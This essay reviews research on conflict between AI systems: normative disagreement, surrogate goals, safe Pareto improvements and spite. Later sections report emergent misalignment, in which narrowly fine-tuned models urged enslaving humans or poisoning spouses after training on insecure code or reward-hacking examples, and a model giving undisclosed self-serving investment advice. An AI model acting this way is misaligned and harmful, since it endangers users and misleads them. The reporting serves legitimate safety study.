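*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a different cause of bargaining failure. Two parties who have no secrets and keep all their promises may still clash because each insists on the split it considers fair. The two AI systems in Kokotajlo's post had this problem because they followed different bargaining solutions.

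A small game shows how reasonable such a disagreement can be. Two friends want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Someone who wants the highest total picks Bach, which gives 5 rather than 4. Someone who cares most about the worse-off friend picks Stravinsky. The Nash bargaining solution is a coin toss between the concerts, because the product of the friends' average payoffs, 3 and 1.5, is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

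If the friends' positions were symmetric, a coin toss would satisfy every principle that treats them alike. The difficulty arises when their positions are asymmetric, but even then some demands are plainly unreasonable. For example, no impartial principle would favour payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10.

Stastny and colleagues used four games to test whether learning programs fall into this trap. Two had one obvious way to cooperate: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a game in which players move around a grid and should leave each other's coins alone. The other two were a repeated version of the concert game and a new coin game. In the new coin game, the players get the highest total by always collecting shared coins together, but this benefits one of them more. A fairer arrangement lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin alone.

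The researchers trained programs using two methods. In the first, each program took account of how its own moves would affect the other program's learning. In the second, a program learned to cooperate according to a chosen principle and to punish partners that departed from it. The researchers then paired programs that had trained separately, much as two companies might deploy negotiating systems developed independently.

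Separately trained programs typically cooperated in the two games with an obvious solution. In the other two, separately trained programs that followed the same principle did slightly worse than programs that had trained together, and those that followed different principles did much worse. These are the scores of the punishing programs in the new coin game, where 0 means complete failure and 1 means the best result under one of the principles.

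| First player's principle | Second player wants the highest total | Second player wants less inequality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 reflects a bargaining failure. Programs in this game sometimes wrongly treated a different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it. When the players swapped principles, the score was 0.92, presumably because each then favoured the arrangement that suited the other.

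A flexible program, which accepts either principle, checks whether its partner is merely following a different one, and if so chooses again at random. Making just one player flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was. But a flexible program whose partner accepts only one principle ends up following that principle, which gives programs an incentive to be inflexible, as in a commitment race.

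These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The programs were small and had exact information about each other's rewards, and the researchers gave them the list of principles. The results show that separate training can produce clashes between well-meaning systems. They provide little evidence about language models, which were all trained on much the same human writing about fairness and might agree more easily.

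### Surrogate goals

In 2017 Baumann proposed surrogate goals for cases in which nobody can be sure of preventing a threat from being carried out. Oesterheld and colleagues explain the idea with an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business. Bob tells his AI agent to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead and is just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100, as she would have by running the advertisements, but Bob loses nothing.

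In the case of the million minds, the steward's owners could make it care just as much about the rival using the same computing power on meaningless calculations. If bargaining then failed, the rival would run the calculations and nobody would be in pain.

Bob has other ways to protect himself. He could commit his agent to ignoring all threats, but that would leave Alice worse off, and she might commit herself first. He could pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to guess how much her threat was worth. A surrogate goal leaves both bargaining positions as they were, so Bob does not need to know who would have won.

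Carrying out the surrogate threat must be as bad for Alice as carrying out the original. In Clifton's threat game, where carrying out a threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 2, making a threat is worthwhile if the chance of surrender is above about 29 per cent. If carrying out the surrogate threat lowered the payoff by only 1, that threshold would fall to about 17 per cent, and targets who give in a fifth of the time would start to receive threats.

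Alice also has no particular reason to switch to the harmless threat if Bob's agent responds to both in the same way. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. However, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Alice may fail to notice the surrogate goal. She would then make the original threat to an agent that responds to it differently from how Bob would have wanted.

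### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned this idea into a general theory. Their players delegate a game to representatives whose skill they trust, and by default tell them to play as well as possible. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a different set of instructions that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the representatives would have done by default. The players may limit the moves their representatives consider and tell them to value outcomes differently than the players do.

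The improvement is safe in the sense that nobody has to estimate how the original game would have gone. In Chicken, two drivers who each expect to dare while the other yields would never agree to a coin toss, but they could still agree to an SPI.

But an SPI depends on assumptions about the representatives, who might otherwise respond to new instructions by playing much worse. The standard theory assumes that representatives never choose a move if another is better whatever the opponent does. It also assumes that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of each player's payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, a later paper on SPIs, adds that if the outcomes of one game correspond to those of a second, and the outcomes of the second to those of a third, then the outcomes of the first and third correspond too.

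Oesterheld and Conitzer's main result connects safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) with these correspondences between games. Finding an SPI means finding a new game whose outcomes correspond to those of the old one and are at least as good for everyone. They also proved that finding SPIs is NP-complete under specific assumptions about the representatives, so no known method is fast for every large game.

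A simple example shows how an SPI helps. Two delegates reach a settlement in 80 per cent of their disputes and clash in the other 20 per cent. A settlement is worth 10 to each owner and a clash costs each owner 10, so each gets

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

on average. The owners now tell their delegates to replace every clash with a harmless token, such as raising a red flag, but to dislike the flag exactly as much as they disliked the clash. If nothing else changes, each owner's average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 each. The owners gain something whenever clashes are possible, even if they have no idea how common they are.

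The delegates must continue to treat the flag as a loss of 10. A delegate that knew the flag was harmless, and acted on that knowledge, would have less reason to give way.

### Whether nothing else changes

The gain of 2 depends on the delegates clashing as often as before and dividing settlements the same way. If clashes rose from 20 to 40 per cent of disputes, each owner would be back at 6, and any further rise would leave both worse off than before the SPI. One owner can lose even if clashes stay at 20 per cent. If the other owner's delegate pressed harder and won settlements of 13 to 7, the first owner would average 5.6.

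A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) does not itself raise anyone's demands, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) expects that an owner who knows clashes will be harmless may be tempted to choose higher demands from the start, much as people insured against a loss often take less care to avoid it. The other side will foresee this and may refuse to take part. CLR has considered two rules that could reassure it. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side joins the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not join.

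Participation independence and foreknowledge independence can give different results. An agent might demand 60 per cent from every opponent because it expects most of them to join an SPI, but it would have demanded only 50 per cent from an opponent it knew would refuse. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. An opponent who refuses then faces a higher demand than it would if SPIs did not exist, which makes a real conflict more likely. CLR has not settled which rule is needed.

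A harmless surrogate threat may also be less risky to carry out than the threat it replaces. In one scenario that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote for their experiments, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. The surrogate threat is to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. Spreading rumours could lead to a lawsuit or make other customers avoid the company, whereas burning its own money probably would not. A surrogate that matches the original threat only in price could therefore encourage more threats.

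Another difficulty is cheating. Bob gains if Alice believes in his agent's surrogate goal while the agent secretly ignores it, because Alice then makes threats that cannot hurt him and never work. If she suspects this, she will go back to advertisements. Two countries that agree to simulate a war face a similar problem if the loser decides to fight a real one.

A suspicious opponent needs to verify the agent's present behaviour and also what it would have demanded without the SPI, which nobody can observe directly. CLR hopes that a surrogate goal might avoid this problem if the owner delegates everything to the agent, since an opponent would then need to verify only that the goal had changed. This probably requires the owner to install the goal before making any demands, because an agent that dislikes the surrogate outcome has a reason to keep its demands moderate, but an owner who chooses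 the demands after installing the goal does not.

The parties must also choose the same SPI. In Chicken, they could replace the crash with an outcome that gives Row 4 and Column 1, Row 1 and Column 4, or 3 to each. All of these are much better for both drivers than the crash, which gives each −10, but the drivers rank them differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. It could bring back the dispute that the SPI was meant to make harmless.

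### When self-interested agents would agree

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether players who choose separately would each want to use a safe Pareto improvement. As in research on program equilibrium, the players submit programs that can read each other. Each player submits the program that seems best given their beliefs about the other's program, but those beliefs can be wrong, so clashes are possible.

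In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both people get 0. If each person believes that the other's assistant will probably give way to a firm demand, both submit programs that insist on their own favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't take place.

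A renegotiation program adds a second stage. It first works out what would happen if both sides used their original programs. If the result is wasteful, it proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both, such as slot 3. If the other program proposes the same replacement, both carry it out. Otherwise they do what they would have done originally.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each player does at least as well in expectation by adding this renegotiation stage if that player is certain that nobody will treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. This is because the player gets what they would have got anyway unless both sides renegotiate to the same replacement, which is no worse for the player. To conclude that players would use renegotiation, the researchers also assume that players choose it when they expect to do equally well either way.

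To deal with the selection problem, the researchers let each program announce a set of replacements it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one that no other outcome in it improves on for both sides. Under similar assumptions, players are willing to accept enough replacements to guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome of the game. This pair of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum. It is 1 each in both the scheduling game and Chicken, where a crash would have given −10.

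The guarantee is roughly what a player would get by giving in completely. Offering that much is safe because it gives the other side no reason to bargain harder. If a player offered more, the other side could refuse the player's favourite outcome and hold out for the more generous offer. In the case of the million minds, the steward's owners would end up no worse off, on average, than if they had paid.

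The value of this guarantee depends on the game. If two AI systems can divide 100 units of computing power in any way, one efficient division gives everything to one of them, so each is guaranteed only zero. This protects both from the damage of a war but does not ensure that either gets a share. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that no better guarantee is generally available, even if the programs can renegotiate repeatedly.

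The argument depends mostly on the condition about punishment. CLR, which employed all three researchers, has since listed several doubts about the argument. An opponent might demand more from anyone who uses SPIs, without examining their program closely. CLR also thinks the procedure for announcing sets needs reworking, because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The theorem also assumes that the players commit at the same time. According to CLR, unpublished work suggests that the main argument does not depend on this assumption, but nobody has checked it thoroughly.

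### Verifiable promises and token games

It is hard to prove that an AI system has a surrogate goal, because the goal is inside the system. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) is about safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises others can verify afterwards. A token game is one way to make such promises. The players write down moves and reveal them at the same time. These moves have no direct effect, but the players have already promised what they will do in the real game for each combination of moves.

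*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) allows the players to pay each other as well. It starts from a version of Chicken in which Column can also concede. If Column concedes, Row gets 8 and Column gets 0, whatever Row does. Column always does better by swerving than by conceding, so a rational Column never concedes. Each cell shows the remaining payoffs on the left and the token game's payoffs on the right.

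| Original game → token game | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 1, 5 → 3, 5 |
| **Row dares** | 5, 1 → 5, 3 | −9, −9 → −2, −2 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The games therefore differ only in scale, and the theory assumes that people play them the same way. For example, in the equilibrium where the drivers choose at random, each dares one time in six in both games. But no outcome of the token game is worse for either driver, and most are better.

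The players create the better payoffs with the move that nobody would otherwise use. If the papers read "dare" for Row and "swerve" for Column, Column concedes in the real game and Row pays Column 3 out of its 8, leaving Row with 5 and Column with 3.

If both papers read "dare", the players draw lots between a real crash and a real double swerve. For this to be worth −2 on average, they must crash five times in 12. The token game makes crashes rarer but does not eliminate them, because a harmless crash would change the incentives and the players might then dare more often. Surrogate goals avoid this problem by giving a delegate a fear of failure that its owner does not share. Token games are easier to verify, but the players themselves suffer some of the harm from failure, which is a serious limitation for a funder who wants to prevent a particular terrible outcome altogether.

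Many games have no SPI of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld worked out exactly when one exists in two-player games where the players can also promise to destroy some of their own winnings. If two different outcomes of the original game are already efficient, no SPI can keep the structure of the game. Neither outcome can change without hurting a player, and because keeping the structure means rescaling payoffs linearly, fixing two outcomes fixes all the others. Ordinary Chicken has three efficient outcomes, so this method cannot improve any of its outcomes, including the crash.

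A promise to destroy winnings can make an SPI possible. Sometimes the only way to improve an outcome for one player also improves it for the other, which would change the game's strategic structure. The second player can restore that structure by giving up the extra gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also considered selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token game's result. With such contracts, an SPI exists in nearly every game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed. In their tests on randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments between players, produced larger SPIs than earlier methods did and produced them much more often.

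*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to someone who decides which game others will play. This person might have to choose between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them $5. The better choice may depend on how they would play Chicken, which nobody knows. But for some pairs of games, the person can work out that one always gives better results without predicting how people will play either. A designer of auctions or voting rules could use the same reasoning to compare designs that each have several equilibria.

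### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals, using language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and recorded how often a model gave in to each. A model with a perfect surrogate goal would give in to both equally often.

At first, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers had to write more detailed instructions before the models' default behaviour was varied and sensible enough to test.

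Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. There, it does not know that the original threat was harmless, so it cannot take advantage of that. Additional training on examples worked about as well for threats.

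The researchers also tested for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because an agent averse to burning money might waste effort preventing it there too. They roughly estimated that the three-step method changed the models' decisions by 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for additional training. GPT-3.5, an older model, refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

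The tests used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were well out of date when the paper appeared in April 2026. More importantly, the tests covered only the target's side. They show that a language model can be made to treat two threats almost alike, but no threatener in the experiment had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or whether to make more threats because of it. The assumption that nothing else changes is therefore still untested.

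### Who paid for the research

A government record lists the US National Science Foundation as the only sponsor of *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, the paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer that founded the theory. Public funding for ordinary computer science therefore supported the field's central idea, although Oesterheld had developed parts of it earlier at one of CLR's predecessors.

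CLR's contribution to the later papers is easier to see. Stastny did part of the work on normative disagreement as an intern there, and four of his five co-authors worked at CLR or had its support. Open Philanthropy supported two of the co-authors, including Dafoe, who was then at DeepMind. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé name no outside funder, but all list CLR as their employer. CLR paid for Filip Sondej's work on the language-model experiments. OpenAI gave credits for its models, Anthropic gave free access to its own, and CLR covered any other computing costs. The Future of Life Institute supported Oesterheld through a fellowship.

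## How far the motive decided the questions

A sceptical reader of the preface to the 2019 agenda wondered if a strong moral view might drive away potential partners, such as an AI developer who hopes to see factory farming spread to other planets. Clifton replied under the preface that a focus on s-risks changes which problems in AI safety come first, but that he had also looked for directions that people with other concerns would value. As an example of these different priorities, he suggested that people who fear s-risks may worry more about nearly successful attempts to give AI systems human values.

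If the motive changed the priorities of CLR and its allies, they should have funded work on some questions that hardly anyone else was asking. Many of the questions should still look ordinary if Clifton also kept other people's concerns in mind.

### Questions academics already studied

Program equilibrium is the clearest example of an ordinary question, since academics had worked on it for decades before CLR took it up. Another ordinary question is how learning programs behave in social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Clifton and Maxime Riché tested the agenda's idea of a joint goal backed by punishment in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, which CLR lists under 2020. A year later, Stastny and colleagues wrote that researchers in multi-agent learning had recently given such settings considerable attention.

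Clifton reported in a review of 2023 that CLR had also helped outside collaborators develop Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy meant for research on cooperation. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University planned to use the game in a project on how AI agents adapt to unfamiliar teams, for which the Cooperative AI Foundation gave him $150,974. Concern about extreme suffering brought money and people to these subjects, but academics would have studied them without it.

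### Familiar questions given new weight

Threats were also an old subject, but CLR had an unusual reason to study how bad they could get. Standard models of war leave out harm to outsiders, who would suffer nearly all the harm in the cases CLR fears most. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024) therefore listed a tendency to make large threats as a separate danger from a tendency to escalate conflicts. It left out AI systems' general ability to act on their own, because CLR thought other evaluators already covered that.

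The motive explains less about the work on simulation-based cooperation. Anyone who wanted programs written by strangers to cooperate had a reason to look for a method that takes less computation than searching for proofs. The motive explains why CLR paid for Oesterheld's time, but he could have found the problem interesting without it.

### Questions that are hard to explain without the motive

Surrogate goals are the most clearly connected to the fear of extreme suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work there in 2016, a year before Baumann published the idea. The only other person CLR credits with independently thinking of something similar is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an article about outcomes worse than extinction. Economists and political scientists had been writing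 about threats since at least 1960, but CLR names none of them as a forerunner in its history of the idea.

The logic of surrogate goals does not require a concern with suffering, and a surrogate goal can benefit Bob's business as much as a million threatened minds. But people who mainly want fewer fights tend to look for better ways of settling disputes, while someone who fears one particular outcome has more reason to ask whether the fight could take place without it. Once the idea of surrogate goals existed, it was easy to justify on other grounds, and public science funding supported the general theory.

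Research on spite is nearly as distinctive. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. This includes hostility towards a particular group and a desire for revenge. They think an AI system could become spiteful in several ways, including through competitive training. An agent that does not mind damaging fights may do well because others give way to it. A system that imitates people may copy their pointless retaliation.

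Spite could also come from a punishment that was useful in training. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would punish any cheating forever. If the threat always works, neither carries it out, so training never corrects its harshness. The agents could then inflict the full punishment the first time somebody cheats in the real world.

Some of the remedies Macé and colleagues suggest would take little effort, such as selecting models by their own scores rather than their rank against others, or replacing zero-sum games. They expect these remedies to matter most if alignment fails. In that case, funders who fear suffering would still have much to gain from them, while those who mainly fear extinction would have little. This difference is better evidence than the choice of topic that concern about suffering influenced the research questions.

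They also recognised that reducing spite could backfire, since rivals may offer worse deals to a well-meaning AI system that seems less willing to fight. They thought the work was only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

Punishment by AI systems is a less distinctive subject. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a language model and a partner start with 100 points each. The model gives the partner 50 points and learns that the partner gave nothing back. It can then give up 6 points to make the partner lose 30. Academics have long used games like this to study how groups enforce norms, so a willingness to punish may count in a model's favour. Taylor's agenda focused more on punishment out of proportion to the offence, and it called for ways to distinguish such punishment from reasonable deterrence.

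The case that concern about suffering decided the research questions is weakest for acausal interactions. Philosophers had argued about evidential decision theory for decades, and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) does not require anyone to prioritise suffering. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported fruitful conversations about this work with people at Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An interest in unusual decision problems, which many people in AI safety share, explains the research about as well as a fear of suffering does. CLR's list of research also includes a 2024 post arguing that ECL may give people and early AI systems little practical guidance.

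### What academics asked in the same years

Some academic work on games between AI systems covers subjects close to CLR's but addresses different questions. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against 240 established strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of these, such as tit for tat. The study examined how well models play and adapt, not how much harm they would do if cooperation broke down.

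*SPIRAL* (2025) has language models play zero-sum games against themselves to improve their reasoning. CLR's researchers have asked whether rewarding models in such games makes them spiteful. Both are reasonable things to study, but a researcher who wants a more capable model has no particular reason to check for spite.

Spite can also matter to people who aren't motivated by concern about extreme suffering. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* treats it as a problem in running tournaments. If only the top scorer wins a prize, a program that scores 50 against a rival's 52 gets nothing, but it would win if it gave up 5 points to bring the rival down to 40. An organiser who wants to find good cooperative strategies has to deal with this.

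The academic projects that CAIF funded alongside its work on spite and coercion were mostly more constructive. For example, CAIF says Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard received $213,707 to develop AI that helps people negotiate in humanitarian crises. The papers and grants suggest that academics often studied the same games as CLR but were less likely to ask which traits would make a failure horrific, though there are too few of them to show what academics as a whole were doing.

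### From conflict to personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk's own choice of research questions changed a great deal after 2022. Of the 23 outputs it lists for 2025 and 2026, 14 concern the personas of language models (one is the journal version of another) and seven concern safe Pareto improvements. It lists no persona research for 2015 to 2023.

CLR uses "persona" to mean a bundle of traits that tend to occur together. A language model learns from its training text which traits go together in people, so further training that brings out one trait may bring out the others. A commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* had similarly suggested that an AI system with spite, sadism or a similar trait might well have the others, because these traits are strongly correlated in people.

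CLR researchers helped produce the best-known example. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. In some cases as many as half of a model's answers were misaligned. This broad change after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

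Later studies on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list found the same effect with milder training. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating the scoring system in harmless tasks, such as writing poetry. One model, GPT-4.1, then encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art and music made 15.9 per cent of its answers to a standard set of questions misaligned.

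Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a remedy. A developer might have training examples written in Spanish and in capital letters, but want the model to learn only the capitals. The developer adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example and removes it after training. The model then answers in English, often in capitals. Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising to the model, so training changes its general behaviour less.

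The same technique reduced emergent misalignment. When the training examples included the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers in general. Certain instructions, including "You write insecure code", could still bring out the broader misbehaviour later. Six of the seven researchers listed CLR as an affiliation.

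The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gave Taylor, at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a grant to study whether showing a model more examples of behaviour that fits a goal makes it more likely to acquire that goal when it is later trained with rewards. The researchers then tested whether rewards in games with a fixed total to divide lead to spite. CLR had not published the results by the end of 2025, and Taylor had left in August. CAIF described the project's purpose as finding training methods that favour cooperative dispositions, so the same experiment could be useful to a funder with or without a special concern for suffering.

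### Whether the motive stayed fixed

The persona research fits CLR's old motive in one important respect. In his review of the 2019 agenda, Shah had seen little reason to expect an AI system to be immoral rather than indifferent to people. Emergent misalignment gave some reason to expect AI systems to become malicious by accident, and someone who fears suffering should take that more seriously than someone who fears only extinction. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* says that CLR now also considers AI systems that want to create suffering outside any conflict, so it puts more emphasis on spite, sadism and excessive punishment.

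But when the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) explained how it chose the subject, it gave practical considerations at least as much weight. Its *2025 Plans*, published that February, called for research on language models that outsiders could easily understand and that would create opportunities to work with leading AI companies. It named three candidates: personas, long interactions between several AI systems, and AI assistants for strategy research. CLR would choose among them based on tractability, fit with its team, and the chances for collaboration. Relevance to s-risks had helped produce the shortlist but was not one of these three criteria.

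In the 2024 agenda, Taylor had been similarly frank about valuing the research mainly for the skills CLR would gain, because a major change of direction within a few years seemed likely.

Some of the newer work could have come from any AI safety group. In one 2026 study on the list of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Claude Opus 4.8 estimated a lower chance that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its maker, than in OpenAI. Undisclosed bias of this kind matters, but it has no obvious connection with extreme suffering. CLR's *A Case for Model Persona Research* recommends the subject partly because preventing malicious personas probably reduces existential risk as well as s-risk. It also concedes that the lessons may not carry over if powerful AI systems differ greatly from today's.

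The stated motive has stayed the same, but it now has less influence on which particular questions are studied. Someone who knew only that CLR wanted to prevent extreme suffering could have predicted its interest in spite, but probably not a study of investment advice.

### Other explanations

Researchers' own interests account for some of the choices. Oesterheld wrote about decision theory at CLR before the 2019 agenda existed, and has continued to study related questions since leaving. The shift to personas coincided with a change of staff. Clifton stepped down in January 2025, and Niels Warncke, who had worked on the emergent misalignment paper, took over the empirical research after Taylor left. Following former staff who no longer prioritise suffering would help show why they chose these questions. If they still choose to study spite or surrogate goals, their own interests probably mattered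 more than CLR's mission.

The wish to publish and find collaborators could explain why so much recent work looks like general AI safety research. But the published work may misrepresent what the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies. In 2022 CLR had not shared a significant majority of that year's conflict research with its intended audiences, and Clifton reported that most of the 2023 work on commitment races and safe Pareto improvements was not public either. If the private work is mainly about threats and spite, the published work understates how much the motive still matters.

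The rise of language models is the most obvious explanation for the change in methods. CLR began testing them in 2022, and it says that advice from alignment researchers that year led it to shift attention to some of its new subjects. Researchers with no s-risk mission also studied personas. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. A paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, described in PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil*, studied evil alongside flattery and made-up facts, whereas CLR's agenda singles out traits that give an AI system a reason to cause harm. The rise of language models therefore explains CLR's interest in personas better than its particular concern with cruel ones.

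CLR's notes from early 2025 could help separate these explanations, if they show how it ranked the three candidates and whether it ever passed over an easier project for one more relevant to s-risks. Rejected applications to the CLR Fund and CAIF would show whether researchers with no concern about s-risks had proposed work on surrogate goals or spite unprompted. A harder test would be a training method that made AI systems much less often malicious but slightly harder for humans to control. Most AI safety funders would probably reject it, and CLR would have to decide how much its original motive still mattered.

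## What the funding has produced

CLR wants to reduce the risk of extreme suffering, so a theorem or a widely read post helps only if it eventually changes how somebody builds or supervises an AI system. For that to happen, researchers have to learn something true about conflict between AI systems, other people have to take it up, and then developers have to act on it. CLR and its allies have made much more progress on the first step than on the last.

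### What CLR counted as progress

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reviews its own work using questions it called "deliberately vague", inspired by those the charity evaluator GiveWell asks about itself. In *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, CLR's staff assessed whether it had built the capacity for excellent research, made progress that helps reduce s-risks, reached its audience and stayed healthy as an organisation. CLR also hoped to consult outside experts, perhaps through surveys, interviews and close assessment of particular papers. A year later it had not done so because it lacked capacity, and it added that its idiosyncratic priorities made evaluation difficult anyway.

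By its own account, CLR spent 2020 mostly building capacity and making internal progress, and it expected to publish more in 2021. It published twelve reports in 2021. Judging by their titles, only four deal with conflict or systems of several agents, and most of the others are about forecasting AI. One of the four was the study of normative disagreement, which two workshops at the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted.

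In *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, senior staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also conceded that their best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or "non-robust", meaning they wanted more research before anyone tried them. So two years after the 2019 agenda, CLR was not ready to recommend anything to a developer.

In 2022 CLR thought it had learned a good deal about why AI systems might fight and how to assess possible remedies. But it had not shared a significant majority of that year's conflict research with its intended audience, partly because much of it was unfinished. Its main public output on the subject was a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on when technical work makes a difference, which "didn't get much engagement". The warmest outside reception CLR reported that year was for a study of alien civilisations, which a researcher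 in that field called "fascinating and complete".

CLR described the growth of its community as modest in both years. In 2022 its staff were in contact with over 150 people who might contribute, of whom they thought perhaps five to ten could be really valuable. They attributed the slow growth partly to their caution in talking about s-risks, which ruled out some kinds of outreach. That caution included the guidelines agreed with Open Philanthropy, which made CLR easier for large donors to support but may also have kept its audience small.

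Clifton claimed significant progress in 2023 on how commitment races lead to conflict, but wrote that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had built up "a lot of research debt", meaning results in internal documents that outsiders could not yet use. His main remedy was a manual for people who oversee advanced AI systems, for which CLR had been developing material in 2022. He planned to draft it in early 2024, with basic advice on using safe Pareto improvements and on leaving difficult bargaining questions to wiser successors. In 2025 CLR reported that it had summarised earlier work on such a manual for collaborators interested in acausal trade. It did not report a finished manual for general use then or in its 2026 update.

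The published results on program equilibrium and SPIs are mathematically solid, because anyone can check the proofs. CLR's claim to understand how real conflicts would start is much harder to assess, since a large part of the supporting work is private.

### What other researchers made of it

In its appeal to donors for 2023, CLR quoted several people who knew its work. Soares thought CLR had occasionally made "small amounts of legible-to-me progress". He considered any progress in the area laudable, but would have endorsed CLR more fully if it had spent less effort on what he saw as dead ends. Kokotajlo wrote that CLR did the best thinking about s-risks and AI cooperation, ahead of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Open Philanthropy or anywhere else. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, said he had learned a lot from CLR's research and that it had shown it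 could produce new knowledge.

CLR chose these opinions when it was asking for money, and Kokotajlo had worked at CLR until earlier that year. The opinions show that some well-informed people valued the work, but not how many others had looked at it and lost interest. Soares's opinion is the most useful of the three because he pointed out a fault.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CLR over $1.2 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's volunteer-edited page *Center on Long-Term Risk*. The fund has no special focus on suffering, and its grants are better evidence than praise that outsiders value CLR's research, because a donor gives up money. But CLR also did forecasting and other general research at the time, so the grants may not reflect the fund's opinion of its work on conflict.

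Use by other researchers would be even better evidence, but there is little of it for SPIs. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld reviewed earlier research on SPIs, they named four papers by six people. Five of the six had worked at CLR or held one of its fellowships, and the sixth is Conitzer, whose lab CERR helped to fund. A short review does not list every paper that mentions SPIs in passing. But the founding paper appeared in 2021, and if the theory had become popular among game theorists, someone outside this group would probably have extended it by now.

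Outsiders have given advice, however. DiGiovanni named Finnveden and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on proof-based cooperation, among those who gave significant input on the 2026 agenda on SPIs, but noted that this did not imply they fully endorsed it.

A commenter who admitted not having read all of that agenda was less impressed. They asked why powerful AI systems would not work all this out for themselves, and wished CLR would choose a topic more clearly likely to matter. DiGiovanni replied that AIs or people might rule out SPIs by mistake before that happened. He added that he had written the agenda for readers who already knew CLR's general priorities, and did not expect it to persuade others by itself. That may be sensible for a research plan, but it also helps explain why few outsiders have taken up the subject.

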